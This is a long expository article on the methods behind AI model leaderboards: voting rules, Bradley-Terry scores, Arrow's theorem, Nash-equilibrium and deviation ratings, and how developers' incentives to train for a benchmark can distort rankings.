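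With unrestricted scores and even sampling, Bradley-Terry still guarantees that A never ranks above B if every voter prefers B. Ge and colleagues showed that this guarantee can fail when a formula computes the scores from the options' features, as in chatbot training. They also found that Bradley-Terry can contradict a clear majority ranking when every pair is compared equally often, as it does with the five voters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found in Arena data that arenas share the Borda count's sensitivity to extra candidates and strategic voting.

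Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pairwise votes are not enough to determine which option does the most good on average. Suppose a new model is worth 3 units more than the old one to half of users and 1 unit less to the rest, an average gain of 1. Another is worth 1 unit more to half and 3 units less to the rest, an average loss of 1. Each ties 50–50 with the old model, and no counting rule can distinguish the two cases, because votes do not record how strongly people prefer one model to the other.

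An experiment in the same work shows what can happen when voters apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three language models to score answers, one on choices based on helpfulness, one on choices based on harmlessness, and one on both kinds. They then gave the models pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. The harmlessness model scored the unsafe answer higher in 4% of pairs and the helpfulness model in 52%. The model trained on both did so in 25%, a compromise that matched neither standard.

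### Other rules for the same ballots

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2023) assembled eight voting rules for ranking AI models on sets of tests, in a framework called *Vote'n'Rank*. A wins the five-ballot election under six of the rules, and B wins under the other two.

| Rule | What decides the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | A 3, B 2, C 0 |
| Borda | One point for each rival ranked below | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
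| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third | A 3.67, B 3.5, C 2 |
| Threshold | Fewest last places | B 0, A 2, C 3 |
| Baldwin | Remove the model with the lowest Borda count, then recount | C goes out, then A beats B |
| Condorcet | Which model beats every other one-to-one | A |
| Copeland | Pairwise wins minus losses | A +2, B 0, C −2 |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | A unbeaten, B lost 2–3, C lost 0–5 |

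The last four rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. They differ when there isn't one. The Condorcet rule then produces no winner, while Copeland often produces ties. Plurality is simple but ignores all rankings below first place, so two similar models can split the vote and both lose.

The plurality, Dowdall and threshold rules would not work on an arena, because they need each voter's full ranking and an arena collects only pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among rules that award points by position, only the Borda count can be computed from pairwise totals alone.

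The Kemeny consensus, which Young's reconstruction arrives at, is the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. According to Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, and raising a candidate on a ballot never hurts that candidate. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the only rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, treats all candidates alike and is consistent. Consistency means roughly that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, combining their votes produces that ranking too.

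Kemeny still violates independence. In the previous section's example of a cycle, it ranks the models A, B, C even though C beats A 55–45, so if B leaves, C overtakes A. The method can also be extremely slow with many candidates, since 16 models can be put in about 21 trillion orders and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Voting-as-Evaluation, an earlier framework by Lanctot and several of the same colleagues, treats each task, or each game between AI agents, as a ballot that ranks the participants. Whoever runs the evaluation chooses a voting rule and gets its guarantees, which may include electing Condorcet winners or resisting clones. Because the ballots contain only rankings, a driving game and a coding test do not need a common scale, but the ballots also omit the size of each lead. Classical voting rules generally assume complete ballots, and Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge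 that it is unclear how well these methods work when many results are missing, which is common in AI evaluation.

They designed Soft Condorcet Optimization to handle that problem and to approximate Kemeny quickly. Like Bradley-Terry, it gives each model a score and looks for the scores that best fit the votes. It uses a different penalty for a poor fit. For a vote that prefers i to j, the penalties are

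Bradley-Terry: log(1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Soft Condorcet: 1 / (1 + e^((s(i) − s(j)) / τ))

The constant τ sets how sharply the second penalty changes. If the scores contradict a vote, the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps growing with the gap between them, while the Soft Condorcet penalty never exceeds 1. The sum of the Soft Condorcet penalties is therefore close to the number of votes that the ranking contradicts. In the five-voter example, the two votes for C over A are no longer enough to put A below B. Lanctot and colleagues proved that their method gives the highest score to a Condorcet winner when one exists.

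They tested it on 865 sets of ballots from PrefLib, an archive of rankings. On average, it ordered between 0% and 4.3% of pairs differently from the Kemeny ranking. In simulated tournaments with noisy results, it recovered the true order better than the alternatives when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also came closest to the best ranking of 52,958 players across 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game.

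*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a recent paper, uses the method to rank 16 candidates, with individual games as voters. Soft Condorcet scores only put models in order, so the size of a lead has no meaning, whereas Bradley-Terry scores predict how often one model will beat another. The search can also settle on suboptimal scores because the penalty is not convex.

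### Giving minorities a place near the top

All the rules above return a single ranking meant to suit the electorate as a whole. Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a leaderboard to include something for every large group of users. Pairwise totals cannot guarantee this, because their two imaginary electorates produce the same totals despite having different preferences. In one, 60% of voters rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, every voter's favourite is a, b or c.

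Under their standard, local stability, the top k models are stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k. With a, b and c as the top three, the limit is one third. In the divided electorate, 40% of users prefer f to all three, so the list fails, but replacing c with f makes it stable. In the other electorate, nobody prefers an outside model to all three, so a, b and c can stay. A stable ranking has to pass the test at every cutoff, but f need not come second, because the limit for a top two is one half.

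To detect such groups, the leaderboard must ask each user for several comparisons. The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues fills a list of k places in rounds:

1. It computes a lottery over small groups of models, built so that no outside model appeals to too many users.
2. From the groups in the lottery, it adds the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. Users count as satisfied if the chosen group suits them at least as well as a random draw from the lottery would about a quarter of the time.
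3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the process for the rest, with about half as many places to fill.

After each round, at most about a quarter of the remaining users are still unsatisfied. To get a full ranking, the software builds lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, then joins them one after another, leaving out any model already listed.

The proven guarantee is weak for short lists. For a list of k models, the limit on the share of users who prefer some outsider is slightly more than 16/k, which is over 100% for a top ten and so rules nothing out. A full ranking built from lists that double in size has a limit of about 64/k, so the proof guarantees nothing within the first 64 places. A simpler version that adds one model at a time has no comparable guarantee.

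Both versions did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models from a set of about 140,000 Arena votes and computed a Bradley-Terry ranking of them for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated users whose preferences clustered around those rankings, with larger categories supplying more users. When users' preferences stayed close to their category's ranking, the top four and top five of the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the stability test. With more variation within categories, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of variation, no cutoff failed. The two new methods passed at every cutoff in all three settings.

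This is evidence of a modest problem. Bradley-Terry failed at one or two cutoffs, and the voters were simulated on the assumption that disagreement follows prompt categories. Real disagreement between people who use the same kind of prompt could be larger or smaller. Haghtalab and colleagues could not apply their algorithms to Arena's existing votes, because the algorithms must choose which models each user compares next. In a stable ranking, f could also stand third because a minority loves it, so its position would no longer mean that most people prefer it to the model in fourth place.

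### When the impossibility disappears

Gordienko and colleagues accept that leaderboards combine votes but doubt that leaderboard makers should worry about Arrow's theorem as much as they do. The theorem assumes that a voting rule must work for every possible set of ballots. If real ballots follow certain patterns, a majority vote on each pair of models always gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. Gordienko and colleagues examined three such patterns, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters.

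Ballots are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favourite position and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, such ballots cannot produce a majority cycle. On MMLU's human ageing exam, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. If each measure counts as a voter, the ballots are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line, and that model beats each of the others by two votes to one.

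The five ballots from the earlier example are also single-peaked along the line A, B, C. The pairwise majorities rank the models A, B, C without conflict, yet the Borda count and Bradley-Terry put B first. Arrow's theorem does not make that result unavoidable, since a leaderboard could use another rule.

Ballots are group-separable if every set of three or more models contains a group that each voter ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. Group-separability also rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. It can occur when some models are both less accurate and slower than others. The strictest pattern is near-unanimity, in which any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

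To see how common the patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects.

| Pattern holds in all 57 subjects | Accuracy measures only | At least one measure of time or length |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-unanimous | 79.3% | 4.3% |

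The high figures for accuracy are less reassuring than they look because HELM's four accuracy measures are so similar. All four check whether the model gave the right answer, and they differ mainly in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow. It would be more informative to know how often tests of different abilities, such as coding and history, fit one of the patterns.

Ballots were also single-peaked less often when there were more models. With three measures, ballots for an individual subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% for nine, the largest set in the study. Even 23% is far higher than random rankings would produce, which supports the claim that real results have structure. But public leaderboards often rank dozens or hundreds of models.

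Older machine-learning benchmarks fit the patterns less often. Gordienko and colleagues looked at PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for testing classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. They compared classifiers on accuracy and two kinds of robustness for PMLB, and on accuracy and two measures of computing time for OpenML.

| Benchmark | Datasets | At least one pattern holds | Majorities give a full ranking | One model beats all others |
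|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

The patterns guarantee that majority voting works, but it often works without them. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majorities directly and publishing the full ranking if they form one. If they do not, the next step is to look for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the last step is to find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let users choose from that shortlist according to their priorities. Of the 19 OpenML datasets without an overall winner, 18 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of models.

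The three patterns guarantee Arrow's conditions only for the ranking within each subject or dataset. A leaderboard for all of MMLU still has to combine 57 subject rankings, which can disagree just as the measures did. For that step, Gordienko and colleagues choose the subject ranking most typical of the whole collection, much as a median is typical of a list of numbers.

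## The view that evaluation is a game between models and tasks

Some voting rules are immune to copies of a candidate, but the usual rules all count every identical ballot, because otherwise a million people who agree would count as one person. On a leaderboard, the ballots are prompts or tests, and how many there are of each kind depends on what visitors happened to type or which tests somebody built. If 300 of 500 prompts are requests for Python code, Python accounts for 60% of the vote.

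A group of game theorists, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider this a serious fault in leaderboards built on averages. They would rate each model against the opponents and tasks that matter, and use the results to determine which ones do. To do this, they use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. On this view, an opponent or task matters if someone playing to win would still choose it at equilibrium.

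### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. It starts from a table of win rates between every pair of models, converted to log-odds:

a(i, j) = log(P(i beats j) / P(j beats i))

An even match gives 0, a 99% win rate gives 4.6, and a 1% win rate gives −4.6.

The table then gives the payoffs of an imaginary game. Two players each choose a model without seeing the other's choice. If the first picks i and the second picks j, the first receives a(i, j) and the second loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. Players can also randomise, choosing each model i with probability p(i), called its weight.

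The next step is to find a set of weights that no opponent can beat on average. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight. Sometimes several sets of weights are unbeatable, so Balduzzi and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

This is the set that spreads the weight most evenly, and they proved that there is exactly one. A model's rating is its average log-odds against the resulting mix of opponents:

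rating(i) = Σ a(i, j) p(j)

No rating can be above zero, because the mix is unbeatable, and every model with some weight in the mix scores exactly zero.

If the Bradley-Terry model is right, a(i, j) is the difference s(i) − s(j). The strongest model then gets all the weight, and every other model's rating is its score minus the strongest model's score. Nash averaging therefore ranks models in the same order as Arena's method whenever the measurement view holds.

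The two methods give different rankings in the previous section's five-voter election, where Bradley-Terry put B first. Nash averaging puts all the weight on A, the Condorcet winner, and gives B and C the same rating, log(0.4/0.6) or about −0.41, because each won two of its five battles with A. All five voters preferred B to C, but this doesn't affect the ratings because only results against A count.

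### A cycle and a copy

Balduzzi and colleagues use a cycle of three models to show what goes wrong with averages. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of battles. The three models tie on average log-odds and under Bradley-Terry, but adding a second copy of C breaks the tie.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Plain average | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
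|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

B now has the best average and A the worst, although no model's abilities have changed. A Bradley-Terry fit would put B about 90 points above the two Cs and about 180 above A on Arena's scale.

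At equilibrium, the two copies of C split the one-third weight that C had alone. A's rating is 4.6 × 1/3 − 4.6 × 1/6 − 4.6 × 1/6 = 0, and the other ratings are also zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding a copy never changes any Nash average.

The guarantee does not extend to models that are really new. Before C was added, A was alone at the top and B was at −4.6. Adding C produced a three-way tie, so Nash averaging violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. A game theorist would reply that C is relevant to A's standing if it beats A 99% of the time.

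### Tasks as opponents

A grid of test scores can also be treated as a game in which one player picks an AI agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Balduzzi and colleagues set this up as a double game, in which each side chooses both an agent and a task. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) showed that a simpler single game is equivalent.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on 20 agents and 54 Atari games. The agents included a human player and a program that acted at random. The human tied for first place with the best AI agents. The researchers concluded that the benchmark had made AI look better than humans because it contained too many games that suited AI and too few that tested specifically human skills.

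That conclusion depends on choosing tasks adversarially. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach unsatisfying because it judges models on the hardest tasks. With raw scores, a broken test on which every model got zero would receive all the weight, and all the models would tie.

The Atari ratings also depend on how the researchers made the games comparable. They rescaled the scores in each game by the lowest and highest in the pool, so a new agent with an extreme score could change the scale. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces Atari scores with four grades, but it assigns them by quartile, which also depends on which other agents are in the pool.

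### α-Rank

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games with more than two players, and there may be many to choose from. *α-Rank* (2019) instead uses an idea from evolutionary biology, scoring models by how they would spread through a population. Everyone in the population uses the same model, but occasionally one member tries another. If the new model does better, the whole population tends to switch to it. A model's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run, so rock, paper and scissors would each score a third. The parameter α sets how strongly the population favours models that do better.

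*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that this works for games with any number of players. However, it does not protect against copies. In the table above, with strong selection, B scores 40% and the other three score 20% each. A population using A can lose to either copy of C, so it switches away twice as quickly as a population using B or C.

### Prompts and models in one game

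A chat leaderboard is meant to compare models with each other on prompts that show a difference. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers. The king receives a score between −1 for a clear loss and +1 for a clear win, and the rebel receives the opposite score. The prompt player receives the absolute value of the king's score, so it favours prompts that separate the models over prompts that are merely hard.

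The one exception is that a rebel that picks the same model as the king loses a full point. Without this rule, the king and the rebel could settle on the same model, and the prompt player would then have no reason to prefer one prompt to another.

Each model's place in the ranking depends on how well it would serve the king:

rating(m) = king's payoff from always choosing m − king's payoff at equilibrium

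Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria of this game in which every player makes a single fixed choice, and these use only five prompts. In some, the prompt asks for a Python function that collects links, and the king plays Gemini 1.5 Flash. In others, the king plays Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also computed 128 equilibria in which players randomize among their choices, each giving the models different ratings.

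Taking the equilibrium with the greatest entropy no longer solves the problem, because outside two-player zero-sum games a copied option can change which equilibrium that is. Liu and colleagues instead start with players who respond only weakly to their payoffs, and gradually sharpen the responses. At each stage, a player's weight on an option is proportional to

t × e^(payoff / τ)

Here t is the option's starting weight, and τ falls from a high value towards zero. If every option starts with the same t, ten copies of a prompt together start with ten times the weight of a single prompt. Liu and colleagues designed affinity entropy, a new measure of entropy, to give a set of copies the weight of one option in total. It treats two options as copies if they lead to the same payoffs whatever the other players do. The equilibrium chosen in this way was less risky for players who might fail to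 coordinate than any of the other 127 mixed equilibria they had computed.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 17 models and 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a test built to separate leading models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on every prompt, for a total of 544,000 judgements. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved by one or two places.

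The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model fell far in the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The contrast between the two methods is more convincing because both used the same judgements.

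They also simulated development in which each new model had to top the current ranking. Successive models specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most when ranked by Elo, but improved across several skills when ranked by equilibrium ratings. This shows how averages can steer development, though real developers have aims besides a high rank.

### Avoiding the choice of equilibrium

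Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the rules of the game don't determine which to use. The choice matters in games with three players because different equilibria usually give different ratings.

Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by using a broader kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a hypothetical mediator randomly draws a plan with one choice for each player, and no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice. The average change in a player's payoff from always making a particular choice instead is called the deviation gain, and Marris and colleagues use it as that choice's rating.

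Their software first finds the plan that minimizes the largest deviation gain. It fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this limit, then repeats the process for the rest until every model and task has a rating. Several plans may satisfy the conditions, but they all give the same ratings, so nobody has to choose between them. Marris and colleagues proved that copies cannot change these deviation ratings, and that a model at least as good as another on every task never gets a lower rating.

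Marris and colleagues tested the method on LiveBench, which has 18 kinds of task, in a game where two players choose models and a third chooses a task. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Claude did well at generating code, Gemini at summarising and GPT-4o at Connections, a word puzzle. Marris and colleagues argue that when no model is best at everything, it is better to group the strong ones than to rank them.

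### When repetition is information

The strongest argument against equilibrium ratings is that people may repeat a prompt because they need the answer. Suppose 90 of a leaderboard's 100 prompts are copies of one coding problem and the other 10 are copies of one request for a poem. Model A beats model B by 10 points on the coding problem and loses by 10 points on the poem. A leads by 8 points on average, but deviation ratings count the 100 prompts as two tasks, so the models tie. A firm whose staff spend 90% of their time on such code should choose A, but the tied ratings would not show this.

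Liu and colleagues accept that ignoring repeated votes goes directly against the spirit of voting theory, but they argue that the prompts on an arena are a poor guide to demand. Anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, and Marris and colleagues point out that arena users may not represent everyone who uses language models. This is a good reason to distrust the raw counts but a weaker reason to discard them, because a leaderboard could instead estimate how often people need each kind of help and weight the prompts accordingly.

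The methods also identify copies only by their results. A prompt about tax law and a prompt about cookery count as copies if every model does equally well on both, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect differences between tasks that do not affect the results of the agents in the pool. Conversely, 300 Python problems do not count as copies if the models' results vary from one to the next. Liu and colleagues found that their rankings worsened only gradually when the added prompts were nearly identical rather than exact copies, but the payoffs in that test differed by at most 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1. Payoffs for ordinary prompts on the same subject probably differ by much more.

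One compromise is to calculate equilibria for narrower uses. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lets the equilibrium vary with the context, and applies this method to ten language models and 8,742 prompts. Users who know what they need could then consult the ratings for their context, much as they can with Prompt-to-Leaderboard's Bradley-Terry scores.

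### Fragile foundations

If the judge makes a mistake on one of 500 prompts, the average changes little, but an equilibrium may put much of its weight on that prompt, especially if the mistake separates two leading models. Liu and colleagues report that a small subset of their prompts heavily influenced the models' ratings. These might be the most revealing prompts or the ones with the oddest judgements, and the calculation does not show which.

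Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps in ratings. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B about 82% of the time, B beats C about 82% of the time, and A and C are almost evenly matched. If C wins just over half of its battles with A, the three models form a cycle and all have a Nash average of zero. If A wins just over half, it takes all the weight and B's rating drops to −1.5, equivalent to about 260 points on Arena's scale, even though B's own results have not changed. In a real arena, where the margins of error are wider than the gaps between leading models, a few votes between A and C could decide B's rating.

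Averages also have a practical advantage. The methods of Liu and colleagues and of Marris and colleagues need a result for every model on every prompt, but a battle on Arena compares only two models, so Liu and colleagues used an AI judge and Marris and colleagues used LiveBench. Liu and colleagues say their software can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware but could not easily handle many more, while Arena ranks hundreds of models.

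### Ties and what readers can make of them

Ties are a normal result of these methods, because every option that a player uses at a Nash equilibrium must do equally well. Arena's rank spreads also produce ties, but those reflect uncertainty and tend to disappear as votes accumulate, while an equilibrium tie can remain even with perfect data. Such a tie is accurate if the models have different strengths, but someone who must pick one model then has to read further. Whether models tie can also depend on the kind of equilibrium. On the Arena-Hard data, Liu and colleagues got a three-way tie for first place with a coarse correlated equilibrium but a strict order with a Nash equilibrium.

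Equilibrium ratings are also harder to interpret than Arena scores. The gap between two Arena scores gives a predicted win rate, which anyone can check against the votes. An equilibrium rating of −0.2 means that a player would lose 0.2 by switching to that model, given the weights on all the other models and prompts, and few visitors to a leaderboard would know how to use that information.

A breakdown by task makes the rating more useful. Google DeepMind's *polarix*, an open-source program for calculating such ratings, includes an invented example with five agents and three tasks. A generalist that scores 5, 4 and 5 comes first with a rating of zero, the maximum. Specialists that score 6, 4 and 3, or 1, 3 and 7, rank lower but still have substantial weight at equilibrium. The program also charts how much each task adds to or subtracts from an agent's rating, which may help readers more than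 the ranking does because it shows where the generalist is weaker.

### Use on public leaderboards

At least one public leaderboard now uses equilibrium ratings. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, run Game Arena, where AI models play games against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a leaderboard for Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk to work out which players are werewolves. The leaderboard ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating", and in January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Game Arena's chess leaderboard uses Elo.

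Werewolf suits this approach because a model must play different roles, and a good villager is not necessarily a good werewolf. *Game Arena* (2026), a paper on the site's methods, describes a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses a role. The paper uses a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, which spreads the weight over as many models and roles as possible, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on the single role that best separates the models. The ratings would then be too sensitive to chance results in that role.

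This makes the ratings steadier but probably loses the guarantee that adding copies won't change them. Liu et al. and Marris et al. both found that copies can change the ratings when a coarse correlated equilibrium is chosen by maximum entropy, and the Werewolf version is closely related. A fixed list of roles contains few duplicates, but developers can still enter several similar models.

Marc Lanctot, who worked on both the three-player game and deviation ratings, has since described a leaderboard that does not use equilibria. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) combines results from ten games, including board games and games based on conversation, by fitting a Bradley-Terry model that balances the games so that those with the most matches cannot dominate. Readers can understand this correction without game theory, though someone still has to choose which games to include.

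## The view that a leaderboard is a contest among developers

Developers know how a leaderboard works before they build the models it will rank, and the simulation by Liu and colleagues showed that the choice of rating can influence what they build. Some researchers give priority to such effects. They see a leaderboard as a contest with prizes and judge its rules by the behaviour those rules reward.

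Proponents of this view argue that a ranking can be accurate when it opens and misleading a year later, even if its rules stay the same. A high place attracts customers and investors, so a developer has a reason to prepare its model for the test itself, much as a school might drill pupils on past exam papers. If one developer does this and another does not, their models' scores may no longer show which model is more capable. More precise scoring would not help, because the scores would still be inflated.

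### A race that never settles

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe the contest as a game in two stages. The benchmark's designer moves first and decides how to run the test. The developers then choose, all at the same time, how much to train their models specifically for it. Each model has a hidden quality, which this training does not change. The training raises only the score, and each developer tries to maximise

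reward for its rank − cost of its training

The researchers assume that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, that extra training helps less and less until the score levels off, and that catching up with a better model gets no easier at higher scores. They checked these assumptions on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using a model's size as a stand-in for its quality. The models' scores closely followed the assumed pattern on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

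Suppose that model A is better than model B, that first place is worth 10 more than second, and that B can overtake A with training that costs 2. If neither developer trains, B's developer gains by training. A's developer then trains a little to get back in front, B's trains more, and they continue until overtaking again would cost B's developer more than 10. At that point B's developer does best to spend nothing. But then A's developer is wasting money, since A would win without training, and once A's developer stops, B can overtake for 2 again.

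No pair of training budgets in this example is a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues proved that, if ties never favour the weaker model, the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody trains for the test. It exists only if, for every model below first place,

cost of overtaking the model just above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium. If it holds, the ranking matches the models' hidden quality. The danger in this model is therefore an endless race, not a stable but wrong ranking. The theorem covers only developers who each choose a definite amount of training, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which they randomise. The paper's abstract leaves out this qualification.

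Developers therefore compete hardest where the reward changes most from one rank to the next. If only first place is rewarded, competition is strongest at the top, and if the top ten are rewarded, it is strongest around tenth place. If rewards decline smoothly, no developer has much reason to overtake a neighbour. Competition is also stronger where scores are close together, as on old tests that every leading model has nearly mastered, or on new ones so hard that every model does badly.

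### Tuning every model before the test

The designer's remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same amount of training for the benchmark before scoring it. A model that its developer has already trained for the benchmark gains little from this, while an unprepared model catches up. Developers also have less reason to do further benchmark training, because every model is on the flatter part of its learning curve.

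Chen and colleagues proved that more shared tuning never reduces the effort needed to overtake another developer. Once there is enough shared tuning that no developer would gain by overtaking the one ranked just above it, the game has only one equilibrium in which developers don't randomise their choices. In that equilibrium, no developer trains further for the test, and the ranking follows hidden quality.

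For Winogrande, they estimate that 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change the order of the Qwen models without shared tuning. After 3,000 steps of shared tuning, it would take 384,668 extra steps. The larger figure comes from extending the fitted learning curves beyond the training that was actually run, and all the models belong to one family.

The shape of those curves explains why a little tuning goes so far. If two models' curves have the same floor and ceiling, the extra training d that the weaker one needs after t steps of shared tuning satisfies

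1 + t + d = (1 + d₀) × (1 + t)^(1/γ)

Here d₀ is the extra training the weaker model needs to catch up without any shared tuning, and γ is how fast it learns compared with the stronger model. For the pair that was hardest to stabilise, the researchers estimated d₀ at about 14 steps and γ at about 0.33. After four steps of shared tuning, the weaker model would need about 1,900 extra steps to catch up, more than enough to deter a developer who values the higher rank at 1,000 steps.

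The leading models on a real benchmark are probably much closer to each other than Qwen models of different sizes, so γ may be close to 1. If it were 0.9 and nothing else changed, deterring the same developer would take about 45 steps of shared tuning. If the higher rank were worth a million steps, it would take about 23,000 steps. The remedy still works in principle, but the evaluator could have to do far more tuning than the Winogrande example suggests.

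The most obvious drawback is that the evaluator has to pay to train every model it tests. It also needs access to the models' weights or help from their developers, which may be hard to get for closed models. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning mixes up how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems and how well it adapts to training. Adaptability may matter to someone who plans to tune a model on a company's own documents, but someone who will use the model as it comes wants to know what it can do now, including anything it learned while its developer was preparing for the test.

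The game also assumes that models have one underlying quality, that scores contain no noise and that developers know how strong their competitors are. It is unclear what giving every model the same preparation would mean on an arena, which has no fixed test to tune for.

### Bribing the tests

A designer who cannot tune the models can still choose a scoring rule that is harder to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare scoring rules using a method from the study of elections. If each test is a voter, training a model on that test's data is like bribing the voter to move one candidate up the ballot without reordering the others. Voting theorists call this shift bribery, and here the price of bribing a voter is the same however far the candidate moves.

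Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, broad classes of voting rules can be manipulated unless one voter decides the outcome. This left little hope of preventing manipulation altogether, so later researchers asked whether finding a successful manipulation could at least be too difficult in practice.

Gordienko and colleagues proved that choosing which tests to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count, and under mean win rate when there are no ties. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can quickly find the winning set that takes the least training on every possible leaderboard.

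This result offers weak protection. It concerns the worst case, and a real leaderboard may be much easier. A known fast algorithm never needs more than one and a half times the smallest possible number of tests, plus one. The researchers used standard software to find exact answers for a leaderboard of 4,507 models. A developer with enough money can also skip the calculation and train on all the tests.

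The number of tests a cheater needs to take the lead is more informative. Under a plain average, cheating gains the most on the tests where the model has the most room to improve. Suppose the leader averages 80 over ten tests and the cheater's model averages 70, including scores of 40 on two of them. Scores of 100 on those two would add 120 points and raise its average to 82, so two tests are enough.

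Under mean win rate, a large gain in a test score counts only for the rivals it overtakes. Suppose there are eleven models and ten tests, and the leader comes first on every test while the cheater's model comes sixth. In Borda points, the leader has 100 and the cheater's model has 50. Training on a test moves the cheater's model to first place on it, which adds five points to its total and takes one from the leader. After eight tests it still trails by 90 to 92, so it needs nine to take the lead.

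Real results show the same contrast. Gordienko and colleagues used HELM's scores for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They supposed in turn that each model belonged to the cheater, and counted how many tests it would need to come first. The table gives the median count.

| Rule | MMLU subjects | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
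|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A typical model is far from first place, though, and the developers most likely to cheat are already close to it. By cheating on ten or fewer MMLU subjects, six of the 21 challengers could take first place under the mean, but only one could under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, cheating on ten tasks would be enough to put 19% of models in first place under the mean and 3% under mean win rate. With five tasks, the figures fall to 1.0% and 0.5%, and pairwise majority is slightly harder to cheat, at 0.3%.

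The calculation favours the cheater by assuming that training on a test always produces a perfect score and never harms the model's other results, and that no competitor responds. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly and can make a model worse at other things. The assumption of perfect scores probably matters most for the mean, because the mean depends on the size of each gain. When the researchers adjusted for how much room each model had to improve, mean win rate was still the hardest rule to rig, but its lead over the mean on BIG-Bench Hard shrank to 0.11 (0.92 against 0.81).

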